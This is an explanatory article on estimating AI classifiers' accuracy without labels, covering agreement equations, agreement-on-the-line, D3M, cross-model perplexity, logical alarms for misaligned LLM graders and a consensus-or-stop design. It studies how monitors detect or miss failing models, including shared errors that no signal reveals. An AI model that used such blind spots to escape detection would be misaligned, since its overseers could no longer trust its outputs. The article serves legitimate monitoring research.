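In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested the three-engine equations on NELL, a system that learns facts by reading web pages. Its classifiers decide whether a noun phrase belongs to a category such as "river" or "beverage". One classifier uses the adjectives that occur with the phrase, another the verbs, another the surrounding words, and another the spelling. The researchers had about 20,000 labelled phrases for each of 15 categories, and used the labels only to check their estimates.

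When the researchers used three of the classifiers and assumed that their errors were independent, the estimated error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, a large amount given that many of the true rates were below 10%. Some estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 50%, although the researchers knew the true rates lay within it. NELL's developers had tried hard to keep the classifiers' errors independent, but pairs of classifiers were wrong together far more often than they would have been with independent errors.

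The alternative method treats every joint error rate as an unknown. Four engines have 15 individual and joint error rates but only 11 agreement rates (six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four), so infinitely many sets of error rates fit. The method selects the set whose joint error rates are closest to the products of the individual rates, so it allows only as many shared errors as the agreement rates require.

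With all four classifiers, this cut the average error on NELL to 0.49 points. It also ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories, and the error was still just 0.82 points with only 50 phrases per category. The relaxed assumption may not account for all of the gain, since the new method also used a fourth classifier. On a harder task, telling from a brain scan which of two passages of a novel a person was reading, the average error was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

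This method would not help the invoice company with three engines. The independent solution fits the engines' agreement rates perfectly, so the method would select it and again return 6.5%, 8.6% and 4.1%, with or without the 100 shared errors. A fourth engine could help, but not if all four apply the old tax rate. They would then agree on every affected invoice, and the method would wrongly select the explanation with the fewest shared errors.

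Platanios later tried other ways to add information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell, 2016) used a probabilistic model similar to Dawid and Skene's, and its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on two datasets. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical rules that link different questions. For example, nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong.

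A company could write similar rules for its paperwork. A document can't be both an invoice and a credit note, and the items on an invoice have to add up to its total. Such rules can expose an error even when all the engines that answer a question agree. They can sometimes rule out the mirror-image solution, in which every engine is nearly always wrong. But they only help when the engines' answers break a rule, and engines that consistently apply the wrong tax rate might not break any.

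### Agreement-on-the-line

The methods above try to find an engine's accuracy from scratch. In 2022, researchers found that agreement can be used for an easier task, which is to estimate an engine's accuracy on new data from its known accuracy on the original data. They built on an earlier finding about image classifiers. If you plot many models' accuracy on the original kind of images against their accuracy on a new kind, the points often form a nearly straight line.

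Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, added a second set of points to this plot, each showing how often a pair of models agreed on the original images and on the new ones. They did this for hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 datasets. Where accuracy formed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. The researchers couldn't fully explain why the lines match.

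The match is useful because drawing the agreement line requires no labels. The simpler version of the estimate has three steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of each model on labelled cases of the original kind.
2. Measure the agreement rate of every pair of models on the original cases and on the new ones, and fit a line through these points.
3. Insert each model's original accuracy into the equation of this line to get its estimated accuracy on the new cases.

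The researchers first converted all rates with the probit function, which turns a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. The converted rates fit a line better. Suppose engine A was right on 94% of the original invoices and the agreement line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2. The probit of 0.94 is 1.55. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.2 gives 1.20, which converts back to 88%.

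A more elaborate version also uses each model's own agreement rates on the new data and needs at least three models. Its estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight datasets where the researchers expected it to work, which was usually, but not always, better than average thresholded confidence. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate of accuracy was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points across all ten datasets in the comparison. The agreement rate can differ from accuracy because two engines conflict whenever just one of them is wrong. In the invoice example, even if A and C make independent errors, their agreement rate of 90% is lower than the accuracy of either engine.

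The method needs labels from the original distribution because the line only converts an old accuracy into a new one. A company that has never checked a verdict can fit the line but has no old accuracy to convert. The agreement line can also stand in for the accuracy line only if their slopes and intercepts match, and Baek and colleagues found that they match only for neural networks, not for random forests or other older types of classifier. A rule checker isn't a neural network, so the company would have to leave it out. With just three engines, it would also be fitting the line to three points. Baek and colleagues made up for a shortage of models by saving copies of a single network at different stages of its training, but a customer who rents a model can't do that.

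Unlike estimates from confidence, this method lets a developer see when not to trust it. On two datasets, photographs from wildlife cameras and slides of possibly cancerous tissue, neither the accuracy points nor the agreement points fell close to a line, and the estimates were off by about five points. A developer would have had a warning, because the scatter of the agreement points is visible without labels from the new data.

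### Engines built to disagree

A company with only one engine can build others to compare it with. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, set out two conditions for this to work. The new "check model" must agree with the engine where the engine is right and disagree where it is wrong. Because both models learn from the same training data, the first condition is usually easy to meet, but the check model may also repeat the engine's mistakes, which makes the estimated accuracy too high.

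Their solution is to train a group of check models and flag the cases where too few of them agree with the engine. They then give the flagged cases provisional labels that differ from the engine's answer, train a new group partly on those labels, and repeat. The share of cases that remain unflagged is the estimate of accuracy. In tests on 59 tasks with images and product or film reviews, the method did better overall than earlier ones. On the wildlife photographs, one version reduced the estimation error by at least 70%. However, the method requires the original training data and new training for each set of cases.

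D3M, the alarm system from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids the repeated training. Instead of estimating accuracy, it raises an alarm when disagreement is unusually high. It works in three stages:

- *Training.* The developers train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over raw scores instead of one fixed set of scores. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different versions of the classifier's answers. The average over the versions is the engine that customers use.
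- *Calibration.* They set aside some data of the original kind, draw many random batches from it, and record for each batch how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the average.
- *Use.* They compute the same figure for each batch of new cases. If it is among the highest 10% of the values from calibration, the system raises an alarm. On data like the original, this should produce a false alarm about one time in ten.

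Suppose that in 90% of the calibration batches, the version that differs most from the average does so on fewer than seven of 50 invoices. A new batch with seven or more such differences then triggers an alarm. The threshold comes from data that existed before launch, so the company doesn't have to wait for an operating history.

The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. With 50 new cases per batch, it raised an alarm 69% of the time on heart disease records from other hospitals, 74% on a newly collected set of small photographs, and 99% on tissue slides from other hospitals. With ten cases per batch, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. On the heart disease records, the alarm rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs.

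On the photographs, five methods that look for statistical differences between old and new data raised an alarm on only 4% to 12% of the batches of 50, about what chance would produce at the allowed false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an older method that also uses disagreement, reached 82%, 83% and 96% on the three shifts, so D3M was not clearly better at detection. Its advantage is that, unlike Detectron, it does not need the training data or have to adjust a model again during operation.

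One test used a model that predicted from Canadian hospital records whether a patient would die within 14 days. The researchers trained it on patients from before 2018 and ran it on later ones, half a year at a time. Its accuracy hardly changed, even though the patient population shifted. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure the distance between old and new data raised many. In another test, the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and mixed in more and more elderly patients. As accuracy fell, D3M's alarms became more frequent. These results support the idea that disagreement follows harm to accuracy more closely than a comparison of inputs does, but D3M would still miss a concept shift such as a new tax rate.

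D3M is hard to use with language models because the developer has to train the last layer, which requires labelled data and access to the model's internals. According to the project page for *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, D3M does not yet work for classifiers made by prompting a language model. A second difficulty is that D3M is sensitive to a setting that controls how much the versions vary. If the value is too high, D3M catches every harmful shift but also raises constant false alarms. The published detection rates come only from runs in which false alarms stayed below the limit.

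### A second model that reads the answer

With language models, a second engine can measure disagreement without producing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give a "verifier" model the question and the first model's answer. The verifier processes this text once and computes a probability for every possible token at each position in the answer, as in the teacher forcing that Zhao and colleagues used for agents. Gorbett and Jana calculate two measures from these probabilities.

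*Cross-model perplexity* measures how unexpected the answer is for the verifier. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t*))

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the verifier's probability for each token, given the question and the preceding tokens. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If both have a probability of 0.9, it is 1.1.

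*Cross-model entropy* is the average entropy of the verifier's probabilities at the same positions. It measures how uncertain the verifier is, regardless of which token the first model produced. Suppose the verifier assigns a 2% probability to the amount the first model gives. The perplexity is 50 whether the verifier puts the other 98% on a single different amount or spreads it evenly over 49 amounts. The entropy is about 0.1 in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

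Gorbett and Jana tested both measures on seven open models from five families, with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters. They used AUROC to compare the measures with the entropy of the first model's own probabilities, and averaged the results over pairs of models.

| Task | First model's own entropy | Better cross-model measure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 0.595 | 0.727 (perplexity) |
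| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.584 | 0.623 (perplexity) |
| TriviaQA with a text to consult | 0.732 | 0.743 (entropy) |
| TriviaQA without a text | 0.779 | 0.750 (perplexity) |

The gain is large on the multiple-choice questions, small on mathematics, and within a point or so on trivia questions that come with a text. On trivia questions without a text, the model's own entropy did better. The evidence for Gorbett and Jana's general claim that their measures beat a model's own uncertainty therefore comes mainly from MMLU. A developer also has to choose between the two measures, and the better one depends on the task.

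The MMLU results support the basic argument for agreement. For one pair of similarly sized models, perplexity averaged nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in the other cases, while the first model's own entropy hardly changed. The best verifiers on MMLU were models of similar size from a different family, and a larger gap in accuracy made no clear difference. Different training seems to have mattered more than greater ability. On trivia questions with a text, a stronger verifier did help, presumably because it had information the first model lacked.

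If the verifier has the same knowledge gaps as the first model, the signal disappears. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance, while the first model's own entropy reached 0.85. The study never used a verifier less accurate than the first model. All its models are also small by current standards, so its figures may not apply to frontier models.

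Gorbett and Jana also tried having the verifier answer the question and checking whether the two answers match. Among model pairs with an accuracy gap of more than five points, this simple comparison did better than both of their measures on every task. The difference was negligible on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749 for perplexity) but very large on mathematics (0.898 against 0.623). The drawback is that the second model has to write a complete answer each time. The invoice company's three engines already give a verdict on every invoice, so cross-model perplexity would at most supplement ordinary agreement there. It makes more sense for a company that runs one language model and wants a second opinion without generating a second complete answer.

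### What each method needs

A company without labels can't use agreement-on-the-line, the self-training ensembles or D3M on its own data. It can still use the calculations from verdicts alone, which depend on assumptions about shared errors, and the cross-model measures, which can rank answers by risk but don't give an error rate.

| Method | Number of engines | Labelled reference set | Access to probabilities | Result |
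|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement equations with independent errors | At least three | None | None | Error rate of each engine |
| Dawid and Skene's model | At least three | None | None | Error rates and a probability for each answer |
| Agreement equations with some shared errors | At least four to improve on independence | None | None | Error rates of each engine and each group of engines |
| Logical rules | Several, on linked questions | None | Optional | Error rates and probable answers |
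| Self-training ensembles | One, plus a group of check models | The original training data | None | Accuracy and a list of suspected errors |
| Agreement-on-the-line | At least three neural networks | Labelled cases of the original kind | None | Accuracy on new data |
| D3M | One, with a special last layer | Labelled training data, plus unlabelled cases held back from it | The engine's internal scores | Alarm when accuracy has probably fallen |
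| Cross-model perplexity and entropy | Two language models | None | The verifier's probabilities | Risk score for each answer |

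## The view that conflicts tell more than agreement

Gorbett and Jana's verifier was most useful when it disagreed with the first model, since agreement could also come from a shared gap in knowledge. Some people conclude that a developer without labels should look at conflicts first. If engine A marks an invoice "valid" and engine B marks it "faulty", one of them must be wrong, whether or not their errors are independent.

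Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, builds a method on this asymmetry between disagreement and agreement. Two experts who disagree on a test can't both be 100% correct, but if they agree on everything, any result is possible, from both being right every time to both being wrong every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

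For a single pair of engines, the conflict rate is one minus the agreement rate, so both contain the same information, but people use them to draw different conclusions. The agreement equations estimate the error rate, which requires an assumption about shared errors. Corrada-Emmanuel drops that assumption and, instead of estimating the error rate, rules out some accuracies with certainty.

### How a no-knowledge alarm works

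Corrada-Emmanuel calls his method a no-knowledge alarm because it needs only the engines' verdicts and a requirement that the user chooses. The company might require every engine to be right on more than half of the truly faulty invoices and more than half of the truly valid ones. The calculation then has four steps:

1. List every possible count of faulty and valid invoices in the unknown answer key. For ten invoices there are 11 possibilities, from none faulty to all ten.
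2. For each of these, list how many invoices of each kind an engine could have judged correctly.
3. Remove the combinations that contradict the number of times the engine gave each verdict.
4. Check whether any remaining combination lets all the engines meet the requirement. If none does, for any answer key, raise the alarm.

Suppose one engine marks four of ten invoices "faulty" and six "valid". Before anyone looks at these verdicts, there are 286 conceivable evaluations, each consisting of a number of truly faulty invoices and the number of correct verdicts of each kind. The engine can't have been right about more than four faulty invoices or more than six valid ones, which leaves 210. (The paper also prints 285 and 235 in one passage, but a direct count gives 286 and 210.)

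The biggest reduction comes from a linear equation. Every truly faulty invoice received either a correct "faulty" or a wrong "valid", so

truly faulty invoices = correct "faulty" verdicts + wrong "valid" verdicts

If seven invoices are truly faulty and only one of the six "valid" verdicts is correct, the other five "valid" verdicts are faulty invoices that the engine missed. The engine therefore caught exactly two, so an evaluation with three correct "faulty" verdicts is impossible. Only 35 evaluations satisfy the equation, because the number of correct "faulty" verdicts can take five values (0 to 4) and the number of correct "valid" verdicts can take seven (0 to 6).

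One of these 35 is always a perfect score, so a single engine can't trigger the alarm. A second engine changes this because both have to fit the same answer key. *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, in the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's software library NTQR, gives an example in which one engine splits its ten verdicts two to eight and the other splits them eight to two. If the engines were checking invoices, the first would mark two "faulty" and eight "valid", and the second would do the reverse. If four or more invoices are faulty, the first engine has caught at most half of them. If four or more are valid, the second has recognised at most half of those. Ten invoices must include at least four of one kind, so at least one engine fails under every possible answer key.

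If the second engine marks three invoices "faulty" instead of eight, there is no alarm. The answer key might list two invoices as faulty, in which case the first engine could have made no errors and the second only one.

The alarm can't identify which engine is failing. It becomes more sensitive if the company can rule out some answer keys. NTQR mentions this option for tests in which one label is rare. If the company knows that at most 100 of its 1,000 invoices are faulty, an engine that marks 300 "faulty" has made at least 200 mistakes, and the company can prove this without a second engine. According to NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can do the computation in less than a second, although the library is for research and education only.

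### Two trials with language models as graders

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, applied an earlier version to three language models: Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model judged whether each of 281 answers to arithmetic problems was correct. To meet the requirement, a model had to be right about more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones.

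Mistral Large marked only 27 answers "incorrect", so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 54 were incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 "correct", so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 94 were correct. Both conditions can't hold for 281 answers, so the pair triggered the alarm. Comparison with the true answers confirmed that both models had failed, but to very different degrees, which a developer could not have learned from the alarm alone. Mistral Large recognised 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, while GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 correct ones and was right on 83% of all answers.

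The second trial, from 2025, is less convincing. It used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human votes on which is better. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the combined vote of MT-Bench's creators. Each could prefer answer *a*, prefer answer *b* or declare a tie, and the totals were 5, 10 and 10 for one grader and 4, 18 and 3 for the other. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that under every possible answer key, at least one grader scores below about 45% on at least one of the three verdicts, so any requirement above that level would trigger the alarm.

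The printed totals don't support this figure. Suppose the answer key has six *a*, 15 *b* and four ties. The first grader could have been right on five, ten and four of these, and the second on four, 15 and three. Both would be right at least 67% of the time on each verdict. The graders did do badly, since one matched the human experts on only one of seven ties, but their totals don't prove it. An alarm of this kind gives certainty only if somebody has checked the calculation.

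Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that the answer key may be wrong. The human experts on MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. If two accountants disagree on 20% of invoices, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more, unless some of the invoices have no single right verdict. He recommends that anyone who builds an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should publish the highest accuracy that all of the experts could have had.

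### The alarm on the company's invoices

The version described so far uses only each engine's totals, which can hide a severe conflict. Suppose two engines each mark 10 of 20 invoices "faulty" but never the same ones. Their totals are identical and raise no alarm, although one of the two verdicts on every invoice is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a similar example and notes that comparing the verdicts item by item would reveal the problem.

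A and B conflicted on 140 of the invoice company's 1,000 invoices. Exactly one of them is wrong in each conflict, so they made at least 140 errors between them. If both were at least 95% accurate, they would have made at most 100. The company can therefore be certain, without checking any invoices, that at least one of them is less than 95% accurate.

| Pair | Conflicts | Highest accuracy that both engines can have |
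|---|---|---|
| A and B | 140 | 93% |
| A and C | 100 | 95% |
| B and C | 120 | 94% |

A 90% requirement raises no alarm, because two engines that each meet it could together make up to 200 errors. But if the engines also made 100 shared errors, their accuracies were 84%, 82% and 86%, all below the requirement. Conflicts set an upper limit on accuracy, and the true accuracy can be far lower because of shared errors. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which can't identify the cause of the smoke. They suggest using enough engines that all of them are unlikely to fail at once, though this doesn't help if every engine uses the old tax rate.

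The same arithmetic can test the engines' confidence. A's mean confidence of 0.94 implies about 60 errors. If B's were 0.95, that would imply another 50, for a total of 110. Since there were 140 conflicts, A, B or both would have to be overconfident. This test needs no labels, but it can miss engines that are just as overconfident and conflict less often.

### How to read a conflict table

The company can learn more if it sorts its conflicts by invoice type. The figures below are one way its 180 conflicts might divide.

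| Type of invoice | Number | A alone | B alone | C alone | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, no discount | 700 | 38 | 18 | 28 | 12% |
| Foreign, no discount | 200 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| With a discount | 100 | 6 | 52 | 2 | 60% |

B is alone most often overall, but 52 of its 80 lone verdicts concern invoices with a discount. On the other 900 invoices, B is alone only 28 times, less often than A or C. Either B handles discounts wrongly, or A and C make the same mistake with them. The table doesn't show which, but it narrows the problem to discounts, and an accountant could probably find the answer by looking at a few discounted invoices.

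The next step is to check how confident the engines are when they conflict. If A and B both have low confidence, the invoice may be hard to read. If A marks discounted invoices "valid" with a confidence of 0.97 and B marks them "faulty" with 0.95, they are probably applying different rules. At least one engine must also be badly overconfident on these invoices, since only one verdict can be right for each invoice.

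Treating the engine that is usually alone in a conflict as the worst one is risky, as the three graders of arithmetic answers show. The table below comes from the counts that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues published.

| Situation | Answers | Verdict of the lone grader, or of all three, was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku alone | 27 | 11 (41%) |
| Mistral Large alone | 122 | 8 (7%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 87 | 72 (83%) |
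| All three agree | 45 | 30 (67%) |

Mistral Large was alone most often and was indeed the worst grader. GPT-4 Turbo was alone second most often, although it was the best of the three, and its lone verdicts were right more often than the unanimous ones. In all 87 of these lone verdicts, it marked as incorrect an answer that the other two had accepted. A majority vote would have been right on only 62% of the answers, compared with 83% for GPT-4 Turbo alone.

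A developer without labels would have seen the counts of 27, 122 and 87 but not the percentages. They would also have seen the direction of the conflicts, which could have led them to ask whether GPT-4 Turbo was too strict or the others too lenient. For invoices, the company should likewise record whether a lone engine is accepting or rejecting. It can't yet judge changes in these counts over time because it has no baseline.

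### An engine in conflict with itself or with a rule

A company with a single engine can also look for conflicts by asking it the same question in two ways. If the engine marks an invoice "valid" and then marks it "faulty" when the lines are in a different order, one verdict must be wrong. This differs from self-consistency, which repeats an identical request.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared two such tests on a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The first test ran a second copy of the model that stored its numbers less precisely. It detected wrong answers about as well as the entropy of the original copy's probabilities, which requires no extra run and reached an AUROC of 0.682. The second test, which changed the order of the answer options and looked for disagreement, added more. A developer with only enough compute for one extra run should therefore probably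 reorder the options rather than run a less precise copy, although the result comes from a very small model.

Asking repeatedly doesn't help when the engine lacks a needed fact. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) studied questions whose answers depended on a definition the model hadn't been given. Disagreement across ten samples and stated confidence were both weak predictors of the resulting errors. Jev, a model that reports a confidence score for its answers, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66 on three sets of questions. If the company has its own definition of a "faulty" invoice and the engine doesn't know it, the engine may make the same mistake every time.

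Negation gives a stricter test, because the probability that an invoice is valid and the probability that it is not valid must add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two systems on 480 such pairs of questions. The sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.064 for Jev and 0.293 for the language model Qwen3.8-27B. In 31 pairs, Jev answered "yes" to both the statement and its negation.

Probabilities can also contradict each other across several questions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share's return was to fall within certain ranges, with each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave a probability of 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for −1 to 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. Somebody who bet on both small ranges and against the large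 one at these prices would profit whatever the share did, and such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit, which in this example is 0.011 per unit staked.

This guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 for the most consistent model to 0.2 for the least consistent. The models' forecasting errors varied much less, but ranking the models by error gave a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is encouraging for developers who want to choose between engines without labels, though the study covered only 15 models and one kind of forecast. Andrews and Sarkar warn that a consistent engine can still be inaccurate. For example, an engine that gives every invoice a 100% probability of being valid is perfectly consistent, even if some invoices are invalid. They also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could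 increase inconsistency tenfold, so a sudden rise may come from a change in the prompt's wording.

A developer should record each type of check separately, because an overall figure can hide a worse result on one type. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make forecasts and compared its consistency before and after training. By the betting measure, violations fell by 33% for paraphrases and 67% for logical consequences but rose by 46% for negation. The overall figure still improved by 15%.

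Finding a contradiction is also easier than repairing it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's probabilities after the fact to make them consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of statements and negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrases, because forcing two versions of a statement to agree sometimes moved both further from the truth. A contradiction is a good reason to check an answer, but averaging the conflicting numbers won't reliably correct the answer.

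Logical rules like those that Platanios and colleagues used to estimate accuracy can also check an engine's output case by case. Developers call such checks model assertions. For example, a due date can't come before the invoice date, and the same invoice can't be valid in one file format and faulty in another. Somebody has to think of each rule and keep it up to date. If the tax rate changes and both the engines and the assertion still use the old one, the wrong tax amount will pass the check.

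### Stopping or asking a person

Since a conflict proves that at least one engine is wrong, a cautious system could refuse to act until the conflict is resolved. Yun's *LOGOS v1.4.1* describes such a system, called LOGOS, which reasons with several engines. One engine checks logical steps, one generates and tests hypotheses, one optimizes under competing constraints, and one reads long documents. A component called LawBinder receives all their outputs and resolves conflicts. LOGOS follows the rule "No consensus → no answer".

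The design suits tasks in which a wrong answer is much worse than a late one. Yun acknowledges that it needs more computation than a single model and that some fields require their own thresholds. The claims about LOGOS are Yun's own, from an article written with AI assistance, and they don't include an error rate or the share of tasks on which the system stops. Yun also doesn't explain how LawBinder decides that a hypothesis and an optimization result agree, although engines with such different tasks may not answer the same question.

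A system that requires consensus stops more often with each engine added. Suppose each engine is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. Two engines then disagree on 18% of questions, three on 27% and four on 34%. In most of these cases, one engine is wrong and the others are right.

The invoice company would stop on 180 of its 1,000 invoices. At five minutes each, that is 15 hours of an accountant's time. What it gains depends on the alternative:

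- Compared with following engine A alone, checking every conflict prevents 60 errors if the lone engine is always wrong.
- Compared with a majority vote, it prevents none under the same assumption, because the majority is right in every conflict.
- If the engines' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 11 invoices, so the accountant checks about 16 conflicts for each error prevented.

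A company that already uses a majority vote might therefore send only some conflicts to a person, such as those that involve large payments or two confident engines. Gorbett and Jana propose using their cross-model measures similarly, to select answers for human review or for a more expensive model. They sorted one model's answers to multiple-choice questions by the probability a second model assigned to them. Accuracy was 74 percentage points higher in the most probable fifth than in the least probable fifth. When they sorted by the first model's own entropy, the difference was only 23 points.

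They also sent the most disputed questions to the stronger of two models. This recovered 80% of the accuracy difference between the models, averaged over all possible shares of questions sent, compared with 55% when they chose questions by the first model's entropy. By their formula, choosing at random would recover 50%, so using the first model's own uncertainty was hardly better than chance.

Besides taking the accountant's time, human review provides labels only for invoices on which the engines disagreed. Each conflict that the accountant resolves adds a label, so the company may have hundreds after a few weeks. But if the engines made 100 shared errors, all of them are among the 820 invoices that the accountant never sees.

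## The view that no signal can be trusted without some checked cases

The strictest view of monitoring is that the accountant also has to check some of the 820 invoices on which all three engines agree. People who hold this view accept that confidence, agreement and conflicts can help a company decide what to check. But they argue, with a proof to support them, that none of these signals can show how accurate a system is until someone has compared its verdicts with correct answers.

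### Identical data, different correct answers

Garg and colleagues considered a developer who knows exactly how inputs and correct answers were distributed in the past and how inputs are distributed now, but has no correct answers for the new inputs. Even this knowledge isn't enough to determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new inputs. The developer also needs an assumption strong enough to leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their correct answers.

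The proof compares two worlds that share all of these data but differ in the correct answers for some new inputs:

1. Find the inputs for which "valid" is more likely to be correct in world 1 than in world 2, and those for which it is less likely.
2. Take an engine that answers "faulty" on the former and "valid" on the latter.
3. On each of these inputs, the engine is more likely to be wrong in world 1, so its error rate is higher there.
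4. The inputs and verdicts are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these gives one estimate for both. It must be wrong in at least one of them.

The invoice company could be in this position. Suppose that 100 of the 820 unanimous verdicts are "valid" for invoices that charge 20% sales tax. Engine A's error rate is 6% if 20% is still the correct tax rate, but 16% if the tax rate rose to 21% on Monday and these suppliers missed the change. The company's data is the same in both cases, so any estimate from it will be off by at least five points in one of them.

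This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that estimates usually fail. Average thresholded confidence, Garg and colleagues' own method, came within one percentage point of the true accuracy on some photographs that differed from the training data. But each estimate depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data can't confirm, so a developer can't tell from those data whether the estimate has failed. Corrada-Emmanuel's no-knowledge alarm avoids this problem because its conclusion, that A or B is less than 95% accurate, is true in both worlds.

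### Assumptions that restore an estimate

Garg and colleagues discuss two assumptions that make an estimate possible for a developer who has old cases with known answers.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but an invoice with given features is as likely to be faulty as before. The developer can then reweight the old cases to match the new mix. If foreign invoices have become twice as common, each old foreign invoice counts double. This works only if every kind of new invoice also occurred among the old ones.

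Under *label shift*, the share of faulty invoices changes, but faulty and valid invoices each look the same as before. The developer estimates the new share of faulty invoices from the new inputs, then reweights the old faulty and valid cases to match it.

The same data can give different results under these assumptions. Suppose an engine marks an invoice "faulty" whenever it lacks an order number. Among 1,000 old invoices with known answers, 180 of the 200 faulty ones and 80 of the 800 valid ones lacked an order number. The engine was therefore wrong on 100 invoices, or 10%. This month, half of the invoices lack an order number, up from 26% of the old ones.

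- If suppliers have simply become careless about order numbers, covariate shift is the right assumption. As before, 31% of the invoices without a number are valid and 3% of those with one are faulty, so the engine's error rate is now 17%.
- If more faulty invoices are coming in, label shift is the right assumption. Half of all invoices must now be faulty to produce this many missing numbers. The engine is still wrong on 10% of the faulty invoices and 10% of the valid ones, so its error rate is still 10%.

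Nothing in the new invoices shows which explanation is true. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for an example with two overlapping bell curves. The two assumptions give different error rates for any classifier in that example, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one assumption gets it wrong under the other.

### Why concept shift is the hardest case

Covariate shift excludes concept shift by definition, and label shift allows only changes that also alter the mix of inputs. A pure concept shift changes the correct answers but not the mix of inputs, so every signal computed from the inputs stays the same. Reweighting old labelled cases doesn't help either, because each case keeps its original weight and the estimate is the old accuracy.

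*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) extended the earlier tests on card transactions to about 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. A simple model, trained on loans made in 2008 to predict which borrowers would default, scored the loans of each year up to 2018. Four monitors compared each year with 2008, tracking the applicants' data, the model's risk scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence.

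| What Solozobov changed | What the monitors registered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All four above their thresholds every year from 2012 |
| Random noise in three kinds of applicant data, including income | Larger shifts in the applicants' data and the risk scores |
| The same noise, plus reversed labels on 2% to 20% of loans | Exactly the same as with the noise alone |
| Only reversed labels, on 3% to 25% of loans | Exactly the same as with no change |

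The last two results were certain in advance because the monitors never used the labels. Solozobov presents these results as a check that no label information had leaked into the monitors.

The first row is more informative because borrowers and lending standards changed so much by themselves that the combined alarm score reached its maximum in 2012 and stayed there, so the added noise affected the score only in 2011. None of the study's metrics measures the model's accuracy, so it's unclear whether the years of alarms were justified. Solozobov calls the set-up a stress test, since a lender would normally update its model during those ten years.

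Solozobov expects disagreement between models to reveal some changes that other monitors miss, but did not test this. That expectation seems too optimistic for pure concept shift, which also leaves the rate of disagreement unchanged unless one engine receives new information. For example, an engine that looks up the current tax rate would conflict with the others on the first invoice affected after the rate changes.

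Many real concept shifts also leave traces in the inputs. If a tax rose from 20% to 21%, most suppliers would charge the new rate, and engines still using the old one would mark their invoices "faulty". The company would notice the jump in rejections within a day or so. Errors would stay hidden on invoices from suppliers who also missed the change.

### Recreating known changes on old data

A developer who knows what has changed may be able to calculate its effect without new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, the software that collects the model's inputs.

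Their main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If recorded listening time falls, customers may be listening less, and more of them will probably cancel. But the pipeline may instead have failed to match customers with their listening records and entered zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before. When customers had listened less, reweighting old cases, which assumes a change in the population, estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cancellations with false alarms.) When the pipeline had failed, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

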